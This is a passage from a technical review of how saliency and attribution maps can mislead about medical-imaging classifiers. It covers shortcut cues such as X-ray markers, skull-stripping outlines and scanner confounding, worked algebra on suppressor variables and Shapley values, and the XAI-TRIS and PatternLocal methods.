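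Researchers can test whether a highlighted marker affects a network's output by moving it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays and recorded the change in the network's output, measured in log odds (0 means an even chance of disease). The uninfected patient's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of disease to an almost even one. The infected patient's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still means a probability of about 99%, so the network must have had other evidence for that image. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the p-values, none of these lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score more.

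The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the images of infected patients. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an uninfected patient's image raised the score by about 6.5, and the map began to highlight them.

To look for differences that the maps might miss, the researchers trained generative networks to make uninfected patients' X-rays resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as one would expect if the data contained real signs of COVID-19, but they also had altered markers and borders. Unlike a map, these images show how a region would have to change as well as where it is. However, the generative networks learned how the two collections differ, not how the classifiers work. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. Because several features had changed at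 once, this result cannot identify which one mattered, and the marker swap is better evidence of a single feature's effect.

Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in images from new sources, so a shortcut based on either could still work there. Part of the remaining performance of 0.76 or 0.70 may therefore come from features unrelated to the lungs. Routine use of saliency maps would not necessarily have exposed the problem sooner. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that groups developing COVID-19 detectors had published only one to three maps each, too few to notice that the maps repeatedly highlight markers.

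### The outline of the brain after skull-stripping

A network clearly shouldn't depend on a lead marker, which has no medical meaning, but whether it should depend on the edge of the brain is harder to judge. Researchers often use software to remove the skull and scalp from a brain scan, a step called skull-stripping that leaves the brain on a black background. This prevents a network from using features such as skull thickness, which the review *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* (2023) gives as an example of something to rule out in studies of Alzheimer's disease. But it also surrounds the brain with a sharp artificial edge.

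Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, examined the effect of this edge with 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls. They matched the groups on sex and age, which averaged about 75 years in both. They prepared each scan with and without the skull, then made three black-and-white copies of each version, each with a different brightness threshold above which voxels became white and the rest black. The lowest threshold left little more than a silhouette, while higher ones also showed the ventricles and then the hippocampus. They trained separate networks on each of the eight versions and also tested them on scans from Austria. The table gives average accuracy, with thresholds as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter.

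| Version of the scan | Whole head, main dataset | Stripped, main dataset | Whole head, Austria | Stripped, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71% | 82% | 72% | 73% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 63% | 78% | 53% | 58% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 73% | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78% | 82% | 70% | 68% |

In the main dataset, skull stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and reducing the stripped scans to black and white lowered it by at most four. Layer-wise relevance propagation placed most of the relevance along the brain's boundary. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on volume and shape, particularly the contour that stripping creates, and made little use of the contrast between grey and white matter.

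The black-and-white scans provide most of the evidence for this. They show that shape alone is enough to reach about 80% accuracy, but a network trained on silhouettes has to use shape, and one trained on the grey scans might have learned something else. The maps provide some evidence that it also used shape. The map for the grey stripped scans had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with the maps for the black-and-white stripped scans, but only 0.13 with the map for the grey whole-head scans. The maps would not have been convincing on their own, because the most relevant areas in the stripped versions overlapped by only about 16%. Siegel and colleagues also suspected layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the maps, of responding to sharp contrasts, and a stripped brain has a sharp contrast all the way round. A more direct test would be to alter the outline in scans given to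 a trained network, much as DeGrave and colleagues moved the markers.

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and the outline reflects some of that shrinkage even after software has aligned every brain to a common template, so the outline may not be purely an artefact. Tinauer and colleagues call it an unintended cue, but they also describe brain volume as a well-established feature. If the stripping software cuts shrunken brains differently from healthy ones, the disease still ultimately causes the difference, and the outline is not a confounder in the way that age is. It may still be a shortcut, because its usefulness could depend on the particular scans and software.

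The Austrian results give some support to this concern. On greyscale scans, the benefit of stripping almost disappeared, because accuracy fell on the stripped scans but held steady on the whole-head ones. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripping had introduced a systematic difference in brain volume between the main dataset and the Austrian scans, and they suggest that this might explain the decline. But such a difference would also cause errors in a network that measured real shrinkage, because every brain would look larger or smaller than those it was trained on. Stripping can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell on all three sets of black-and-white whole-head scans, in one case from 73% to 52%. The Austrian patients and controls also came from two different studies, which may have introduced other differences. The outline probably reflects both real shrinkage and the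 way the software cuts, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), from the same group, found a similar pattern with iron-sensitive scans. Accuracy was 64% on whole-head scans and 77% after stripping. A third network, trained on whole-head scans with an objective that rewarded relevance inside the brain, reached 76%. The maps for the stripped scans showed more dependence on the brain's outline and volume, while the third network's maps emphasised the basal ganglia, deep brain structures where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Relevance inside the brain is weak evidence of what the third network learned, because training forced it there, but nothing in the objective favoured the basal ganglia. The maps therefore suggest that two networks with nearly the same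 accuracy had learned different things.

### Scanner and hospital routine in hip radiographs

A patient who has fallen and can't walk is likely to have an urgent X-ray in an emergency department. Someone with long-standing hip pain may wait weeks for an X-ray at an outpatient clinic, where it is taken on a different machine. The scanner then becomes associated with fractures even though it doesn't cause them. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of confounding in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture.

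A network trained on the X-rays predicted all 20 variables tested better than chance: fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

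To find out whether the fracture predictions depended on these other variables, the researchers tested the same network on different sets of patients. Each set contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without (the controls), which were chosen by a different rule each time. With random controls, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching the controls to the fracture patients on age and sex hardly changed it (0.76), but also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, indistinguishable from chance.

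This is strong evidence that the network predicted fractures indirectly. It also shows that matching a sample only on age and sex does little to rule out confounding. But the design of the network made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, used a network trained on everyday photographs to extract features, and condensed these into ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This process preserved the scanner's influence but might have removed a thin fracture line.

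A different hip-fracture network, which William Gale and colleagues trained on X-rays from Adelaide, Australia, kept an AUROC of 0.99 after similar matching. Its developers had about twice as many training images, with a higher proportion of fractures, and they cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the AUROC would probably have fallen if the network had relied mainly on hospital routine.

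A network that relies on patient and hospital variables can mislead a doctor even when its predictions are accurate on average. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the network's score as separate evidence, although the score may already reflect signs of the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss is small, but a doctor could not detect it from an attribution map that highlights the hip.

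### Contrast and sharpness

A scanner can leave its signature in the contrast or sharpness of the entire picture. Suppose that a network measures only contrast, calculated as the variance of the brightness $x_i$ of $N$ pixels around their mean $m$. The score and its gradient map are then

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - m)^2, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right| = \frac{2}{N}\,|x_i - m|$$

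If a network measures image contrast, its gradient map is brightest where the image is unusually dark or light. On a chest X-ray, these areas include the air-filled lungs and the dense tissue around the spine. The map is faithful, since changing these pixels would change the contrast most, but a reader who saw the highlighted lungs might well conclude that the network had found signs of lung disease. If the network measured average brightness instead, every pixel would have the same gradient and the map would be a uniform colour. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why highlighted lungs in a COVID-19 detector are only weak evidence that it uses signs of the disease.

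*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check data for contrast and sharpness differences before training a diagnostic network. The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only this change, because the images contained no disease. The researchers then tested these networks on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. The networks scored close to chance at separating the two diagnoses (AUROC 0.47 to 0.56), but separated them perfectly after the researchers added a contrast or sharpness difference between the two groups of patients.

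When Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, they could partly separate infected from uninfected patients by sharpness (0.84) and contrast (0.81). The figures were between 0.45 and 0.56 in three collections from clinical sources. One of these included infected patients from the Valencia region, as DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset did, but its uninfected patients came from the same group of hospitals and the same months as the infected ones. The choice of comparison group evidently matters a great deal.

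A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx reached an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three clinical collections. One trained on the Henry Ford data reached 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The second network would be much more useful in a hospital, despite its lower score on its own test images. The detectors show that contrast and sharpness cues were available to the COVIDx network, but these results do not prove that it used them or that they caused its failure. Its perfect score on COVIDx suggests that it had other cues as well. Cropping the images would remove markers at the edge, but would leave differences in contrast and sharpness inside the lungs.

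### Race in chest X-rays

Contrast is simple to define, so Zhang and colleagues could add it to images deliberately, but no one knows what visibly differs between images of patients of different races. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally consider the task close to impossible.

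The obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with 0.61 at most, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. The networks still performed well after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

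Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find which parts of the X-rays revealed race. Covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so other parts of the image also contained evidence. Networks could predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the whole image. When the researchers divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the full image. Predictions remained accurate even when a filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

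This redundancy is a particular problem for occlusion maps. When a grey square covers one part of the image, the network can get the same information from the rest, so the output barely changes. The map may give every region a low score, although almost any one of them would have been enough for the prediction.

Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, compared eight attribution methods on a network that predicts race from chest X-rays. They tested whether the region each method ranked highest was enough to predict race by itself, and whether removing it made the network predict wrongly. With regions covering 30% of the image, only RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes, passed both tests. Removal is the more demanding test, since Gichoya and colleagues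 had found that much smaller areas could be enough to predict race. RISE evidently identified pixels that mattered to this network. But a region that large does not show a doctor what to look for, and in 2024 DeGrave still described the basis of race prediction as unexplained.

If a network can be trained to predict race from an image, the image contains information about race, but this does not show that networks trained to diagnose disease use it. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that some do, because earlier studies had found that diagnostic networks make different errors in different racial groups, but they did not test this. If a diagnostic network did rely on race, developers could not remove the information by cropping out a marker, and probably not by covering any single region. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers record patients' race where possible and compare a model's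 performance between racial groups.

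## What the algebra says about correlated features

In a clinical dataset, nobody knows exactly which pixels carry signs of disease, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising attribution map is wrong. An artificial problem with two features and a known rule for generating the data avoids this difficulty, because one can calculate the best possible classifier and the attributions each method gives for it. These attributions depend heavily on how the features are correlated, and the results have led researchers to disagree about what an attribution map should show.

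### An uninformative feature with a large weight

In 2014 a group led by the neuroimaging researcher Stefan Haufe used small examples to warn that the weights of a linear model can mislead. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, turned the warning into formulas for many methods of explainable AI, or XAI. Their label $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model receives two features:

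$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a pixel on the object and $x_2$ the brightness of a background pixel under the same changing light. $x_2$ has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot predict the label on its own.

When the noise is normally distributed, the best classifier is a weighted sum of the features. Its weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$ multiplied by the difference between the class averages, which lies entirely in $x_1$:

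$$w \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & c\,s_1 s_2 \\ c\,s_1 s_2 & s_2^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -c\,s_1/s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The best guess at $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the second weight subtracts this guess from $x_1$. For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71 after scaling to unit length, so the uninformative feature weighs about as much as the informative one. The subtraction raises accuracy from 87% to 97%. Wilming and colleagues also give an example in which the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it.

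The table shows the importance that four methods give to the two features, calculated for the same values of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $c$. Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Informative feature $x_1$ | Suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

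The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights. Pixel flipping deletes a feature, here by setting its weight to zero, and measures how much the squared error grows. For $x_2$ the increase is $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of $x_1$ (0.70). Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the examples. Its score for $x_2$ is twice as large, because shuffling removes the useful correction and also adds noise from another example's $x_2$.

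Researchers often use pixel flipping to judge whether a map is faithful. In this problem, a map that highlights the suppressor would pass that test, and in one sense it should, because the output does depend on $x_2$. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one image) also give the suppressor a non-zero score.

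The pattern in the last row comes from the 2014 work. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\, w^\top x)$$

For the suppressor this gives $\alpha\,c\,s_1s_2 - \alpha\,c\,s_1s_2 = 0$. The terms cancel because the classifier's weights are optimal. If the output were still correlated with $x_2$, it would contain noise that a different weight could remove, which would improve the classifier. A poorly trained model, or one whose training penalises large weights, may therefore not give exactly zero. Unlike a gradient map, the pattern also requires data to estimate the covariance.

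### Age, cortex and ventricles: an invented example

The suppressor problem has no confounder. The following example, which is invented and does not come from a published study, has both. Let $D$ be 1 for patients and 0 for controls, and let $A$ be age on an arbitrary scale. A linear model receives two measurements from a brain scan, the thinning of the cortex ($x_1$) and the width of the ventricles ($x_2$):

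$$A = \delta D + e_A, \qquad x_1 = D + bA + e_1, \qquad x_2 = A + e_2$$

The noise terms are independent, with variance 1 for $e_A$ and $e_1$ and 0.25 for $e_2$. The number $\delta$ says how much older the patients are on average, and $b$ says how strongly age thins the cortex. The disease thins the cortex by one unit and does nothing to the ventricles. The same calculation as before gives the weights of the best linear classifier:

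$$w_1 = \frac{1.25 + 0.25\,b\delta}{1.25 + 0.25\,b^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\delta - b}{1.25 + 0.25\,b^2}$$

The next table lists four cases. Its last two columns give each model's AUROC on new people, first with patients older than controls ($\delta = 1$) and then with the ages matched ($\delta = 0$).

| Training data | Cortex weight | Ventricle weight | AUROC, patients older | AUROC, ages matched |
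|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age spares the cortex ($b=0$); patients older | 1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Age spares the cortex ($b=0$); ages matched | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Age thins the cortex ($b=1$); patients older | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Age thins the cortex ($b=1$); ages matched | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The first two rows show what most people would expect. When patients are older, the model uses the ventricles as a sign of age, and it stops doing so after matching. This is how people usually interpret the HIV maps in which the ventricles faded once age was removed.

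When age also thins the cortex, the order reverses. If the patients are older on average, wide ventricles make it more likely that a person is old, and therefore a patient, but also more likely that age rather than the disease has thinned the cortex. For $\delta = b$ these two effects cancel and the ventricles receive no weight. A map of this model would show only the cortex, the one region the disease affects, even though half of the difference in cortical thinning between the groups comes from age. A reader might wrongly conclude from the map that age had played no part.

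When a model is trained on groups matched for age, age no longer helps to identify patients, but it still adds noise to the cortical measurement. The model corrects for this by giving ventricle width a negative weight, which makes the ventricles a suppressor and highlights them in the saliency map. A researcher who expected matching to remove them from the map might conclude that the matching had failed or that the disease affects the ventricles. Yet this model is the better of the two on matched patients, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.69. The correction is incomplete because ventricle width is an imperfect measure of age, so age still has some influence on the model's output.

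Confounding can add a region to a saliency map or erase one, and so can removing the confounder. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the change in the map alone without knowing how age affects both regions.

Matching only the test set does not change a linear model's gradient map, because the weights are fixed once training ends. The map for the model in the first row shows the same ventricles whether or not the test subjects are matched for age, but the model's AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.70 when they are. A deep network's gradients differ from image to image, so its average map could change with the test group even though the network is the same.

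The pattern does not resolve the question either. For the best linear classifier, it is proportional to the difference between the group averages, which for cortex and ventricles is (1, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 0) in the four rows. It therefore marks the ventricles in the third row, where the model ignores them, and omits them in the fourth, where the model uses them. It removes the suppressor but not the confounder, because a group difference due to age affects the pattern in the same way as one due to the disease.

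### The statistical association property

Whether the pattern's answer in the fourth row is a success or a failure depends on what "important" should mean. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence a model's decision from features that are statistically related to the label. They propose that only the second kind should count as important. Haufe and colleagues call the resulting requirement the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the importance that a method gives to feature $X_j$, and $Y$ is the label, then

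$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

In words, a method may give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature and the label are statistically dependent.

Wilming and colleagues mainly argue that people can misread saliency maps. A model may need a patient's sex only to correct a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, much as it may need age to correct blood pressure. Its explanation then shows sex as important even if the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a clinician could easily conclude that sex is related to the disease or even helps to cause it.

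The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model might use the attribute to predict how well somebody will work, or to cancel the attribute's influence on another feature, which makes the output less dependent on the attribute. The weight alone doesn't distinguish these cases, although a regulator would judge them very differently. *Feature salience* (2026) gives a comparable example for images, in which a model may need to detect a watermark printed over an object in order to subtract it.

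The property is necessary but not sufficient for importance, and confounded features satisfy it easily. The ventricles in the first row of the age example are associated with the diagnosis, so a method that highlights them doesn't violate the property. Haufe and colleagues argue that the property is still needed for finding confounders, because if a method also highlights suppressors, the user can't tell the two apart. This is correct for a user who has only the map, but one who also has the data can test separately whether a highlighted region is associated with the label.

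Showing suppressors on the map can help developers foresee some failures. Suppose the classifier from the two-feature problem is moved to a hospital where the noise in the two features is unrelated. It still subtracts $x_2$, which now only adds noise, so its accuracy falls from 97% to 81%. A classifier that used $x_1$ alone would have stayed at 87%. To foresee this failure, a developer would need to know that the model depends on $x_2$, but a map that obeyed the statistical association property would hide that dependence.

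The property also works poorly for features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the features are two independent coin tosses and the label is whether they differ (exclusive or, XOR). Each toss alone is unrelated to the label, but together they determine it completely. If the property were applied feature by feature, no method could mark either toss as important. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough for this reason. The exception is relevant to images because tumour shape, or the relation between two brain regions, could well be informative in this way.

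### Two ways to calculate a Shapley value

Researchers have had much the same argument about Shapley values, a method of sharing credit that comes from game theory. The method reveals the input features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the model's expected output when its turn comes. To calculate an expected output from a set $S$ of revealed features, it has to fill in the others somehow. There are two common choices:

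$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first, known as marginal or interventional, draws the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ from the whole population. The second, known as conditional or observational, draws them only from cases that share the revealed values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal method with the example of a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two features are binary and always equal. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which is half a point above the average. The conditional method divides this half point equally between the features, because learning $x_2$ also reveals $x_1$. The marginal method gives all of it to $x_1$. Janzing and his co-authors regard the inputs as causes of the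 model's output, however the quantities they represent are related in the world, so they consider it an error to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

A drawback of the marginal method is that it evaluates $x_1 = 1$ partly by pairing it with $x_2 = 0$, a combination that never occurs. With images, this can mean feeding the network pictures unlike any it was trained on, as occlusion does when it covers part of an image with a grey square.

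Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the marginal and conditional methods suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data from 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so the marginal method gave it no credit. The conditional method gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs. They note that the conditional method could therefore help to reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

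Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on two practical tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each borrower, they took up to ten features with the highest Shapley values and reset them to the population average. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, since the marginal score of a feature equals the change in output from resetting it. The result still shows that the marginal score is useful for predicting how the model will respond to altered inputs, though not whether the borrower would actually become more likely to repay.

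The second task imitated a search for the genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. The inputs were real measurements of 1,000 genes, and the researchers generated an artificial response from 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. With the elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, the marginal method did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, it may therefore be easier to change the model than the explanation method.

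"True to the data" does not mean free of suppressors. In the two-feature problem, Wilming and colleagues found that both kinds of Shapley value give the suppressor a non-zero score, and that its conditional score also varies with $x_1$. Martin and Haufe explain why with an example about diabetes. A patient's blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates $C$ eaten at breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$):

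$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

A glucose reading of 125 is equally typical of someone with diabetes who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. For a given reading, a high-carbohydrate breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. The conditional Shapley value for carbohydrates is negative when intake is high, as if one big breakfast protected against the disease. Statisticians call this collider bias, where holding a common effect fixed creates an association between two unrelated causes.

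To remove the bias, Martin and Haufe propose replacing observation with intervention in the outside world. In their version, carbohydrates are scored by how much breakfast would help predict diabetes if somebody had set the glucose level by hand. The level would then depend on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so carbohydrates receive a score of zero. The marginal method, by contrast, changes only the numbers that enter the model. Martin and Haufe's method requires a causal diagram of all the features and assumes that the diagram includes every common cause. Such a diagram is hard to draw for the pixels of a scan, and the assumption is hard to satisfy because an unrecorded confounder, such as the patient's age, would violate it.

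A reading that is true to the model suits anyone who has to predict the model's behaviour, such as a borrower seeking a different decision or an engineer preparing for a new scanner. A reading that is true to the data suits a neuroscientist who wants to find regions related to a disease and has no interest in the particular network. Checking a diagnostic model for confounding requires knowing both that the output depends on a region and whether that region is related to the label through the disease or through something else. A single score per pixel cannot convey both, and the second requires information that neither the model nor the images contain.

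### XAI-TRIS: testing maps against a known answer

The formulas above concern linear models, and most image models are not linear. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to see how far the problem extends. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The label depends on the shapes in one of four ways:

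- In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but each shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label says whether the two match.

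The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape shares noise with pixels inside it, and a network can use the outer pixel to remove that noise from the inner ones. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 40,000 images per task and applied 16 attribution methods. They scored each map by the share of its total importance that fell on the shapes, and by how far the highlighting would have to move to coincide with them.

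Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as the algebra suggests. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that doesn't use the model. No method was consistently best, and models with similar accuracy often produced quite different maps.

Some of the decline between backgrounds could be due to fainter shapes. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the shapes separately for each task and background, so that the models reached an average accuracy of at least 80%, and the strength often differed between backgrounds. In the rigid task, for example, the shapes had a relative weight of 0.575 on independent noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise. The edge filter also had an advantage, because a tetromino has clear borders and smoothed noise has few, but it would have more difficulty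 detecting a blurred lesion.

The scoring is based on the data-based side of the dispute, so a map that correctly showed a network using background pixels to remove noise would lose points. Low scores therefore mean that the highlighted pixels are often unrelated to the label, which is a serious problem for a reader looking for signs of disease, but they do not prove that the maps misrepresent the models. The XOR task departs from the strict definition. Each pixel of the shapes is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and his co-authors still count the shapes as important because the label depends on them by construction.

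If correlations between pixels create suppressors, removing the correlations before training might help. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five transformations that do this on a smaller version of the benchmark. Three brought the average scores close to those for independent noise, although the gain varied between methods and models.

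In the two-feature problem, however, those three still left weight on the suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other cannot predict, reduced the weight to zero. It succeeded partly because it moved the subtraction from the model into the data preparation. The new first feature, $x_1 - (c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, is itself the best classifier. The result does not hold with more than two features, and partial regression was among the least effective of the five methods on the benchmark.

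### PatternLocal

The pattern method gives one map for an entire linear model, while a doctor usually wants an explanation of one patient's image. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, extends the pattern to single images and non-linear networks. In its most common form it works as follows:

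1. Divide the image into patches, or superpixels, to reduce the number of features.
2. Hide random combinations of patches, record the network's output each time, and fit a weighted sum to the results. This is LIME, and it yields a weight for each patch.
3. Take real images from the training data, describe them by the same patches, and give more weight to those that resemble the image in question.
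4. Apply the weighted sum from step 2 to each of these images, which gives an approximate output $\tilde y$.
5. For each patch, calculate how strongly its value varies with $\tilde y$ across the images. This number is the patch's importance.

With $h$ for the vector of patch values, the last step is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when similar images are scarce. The calculation uses the approximate output and not the true label, so that the map still describes the model.

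Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with an XOR problem. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the label, which says whether they have the same sign. The model sees them only through noise $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$ it is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor $x_3$ receives the largest score. The three weights satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$ for any signals. The covariance of $x_3$ with the approximate output is the variance of $d$ multiplied by this sum, so PatternLocal gives the suppressor a score of zero. In the example, the scores of the other two features remain proportional to −1 and 2.

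This derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. If step 3 includes only images extremely similar to the one being explained, the features vary almost independently within that small group, and the result moves back towards the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough to describe the network near one image. In the published simulation, the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

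On XAI-TRIS, with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, it did no better than the edge filters and sometimes did worse. The researchers chose each method's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, by comparing maps with the known answer on a separate set of images. This is fair among methods with adjustable settings, but hospitals have no known answer to tune against, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice.

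The results on brain scans are less favourable to PatternLocal. The second benchmark uses real MRI slices with artificial lesions, which the network has to classify as compact or irregular. Over complete maps, PatternLocal had an average distance error of 0.166, slightly better than LIME (0.171) but worse than the Laplace filter (0.131) and integrated gradients (0.101). About 97% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 89% for integrated gradients. PatternLocal had the lowest distance error when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only patches with an importance above 0.9, which they consider more realistic because users tend to look at the brightest areas. But the ranking depends on the cutoff, and the full maps do not support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms the other methods.

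PatternLocal also needs representative training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model may be unable to obtain for privacy reasons. The same patch must show roughly the same thing in every image, which is reasonable for brain scans aligned to a common template but not for ordinary photographs. Because the method looks for regions that vary with the model's output, it keeps any region that tracks a confounder the model has learned. If patients are older than controls in the training images, widened ventricles can remain on the map even if the method removes the suppressors.

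## Do maps follow the model or the picture? Randomization and watermark experiments

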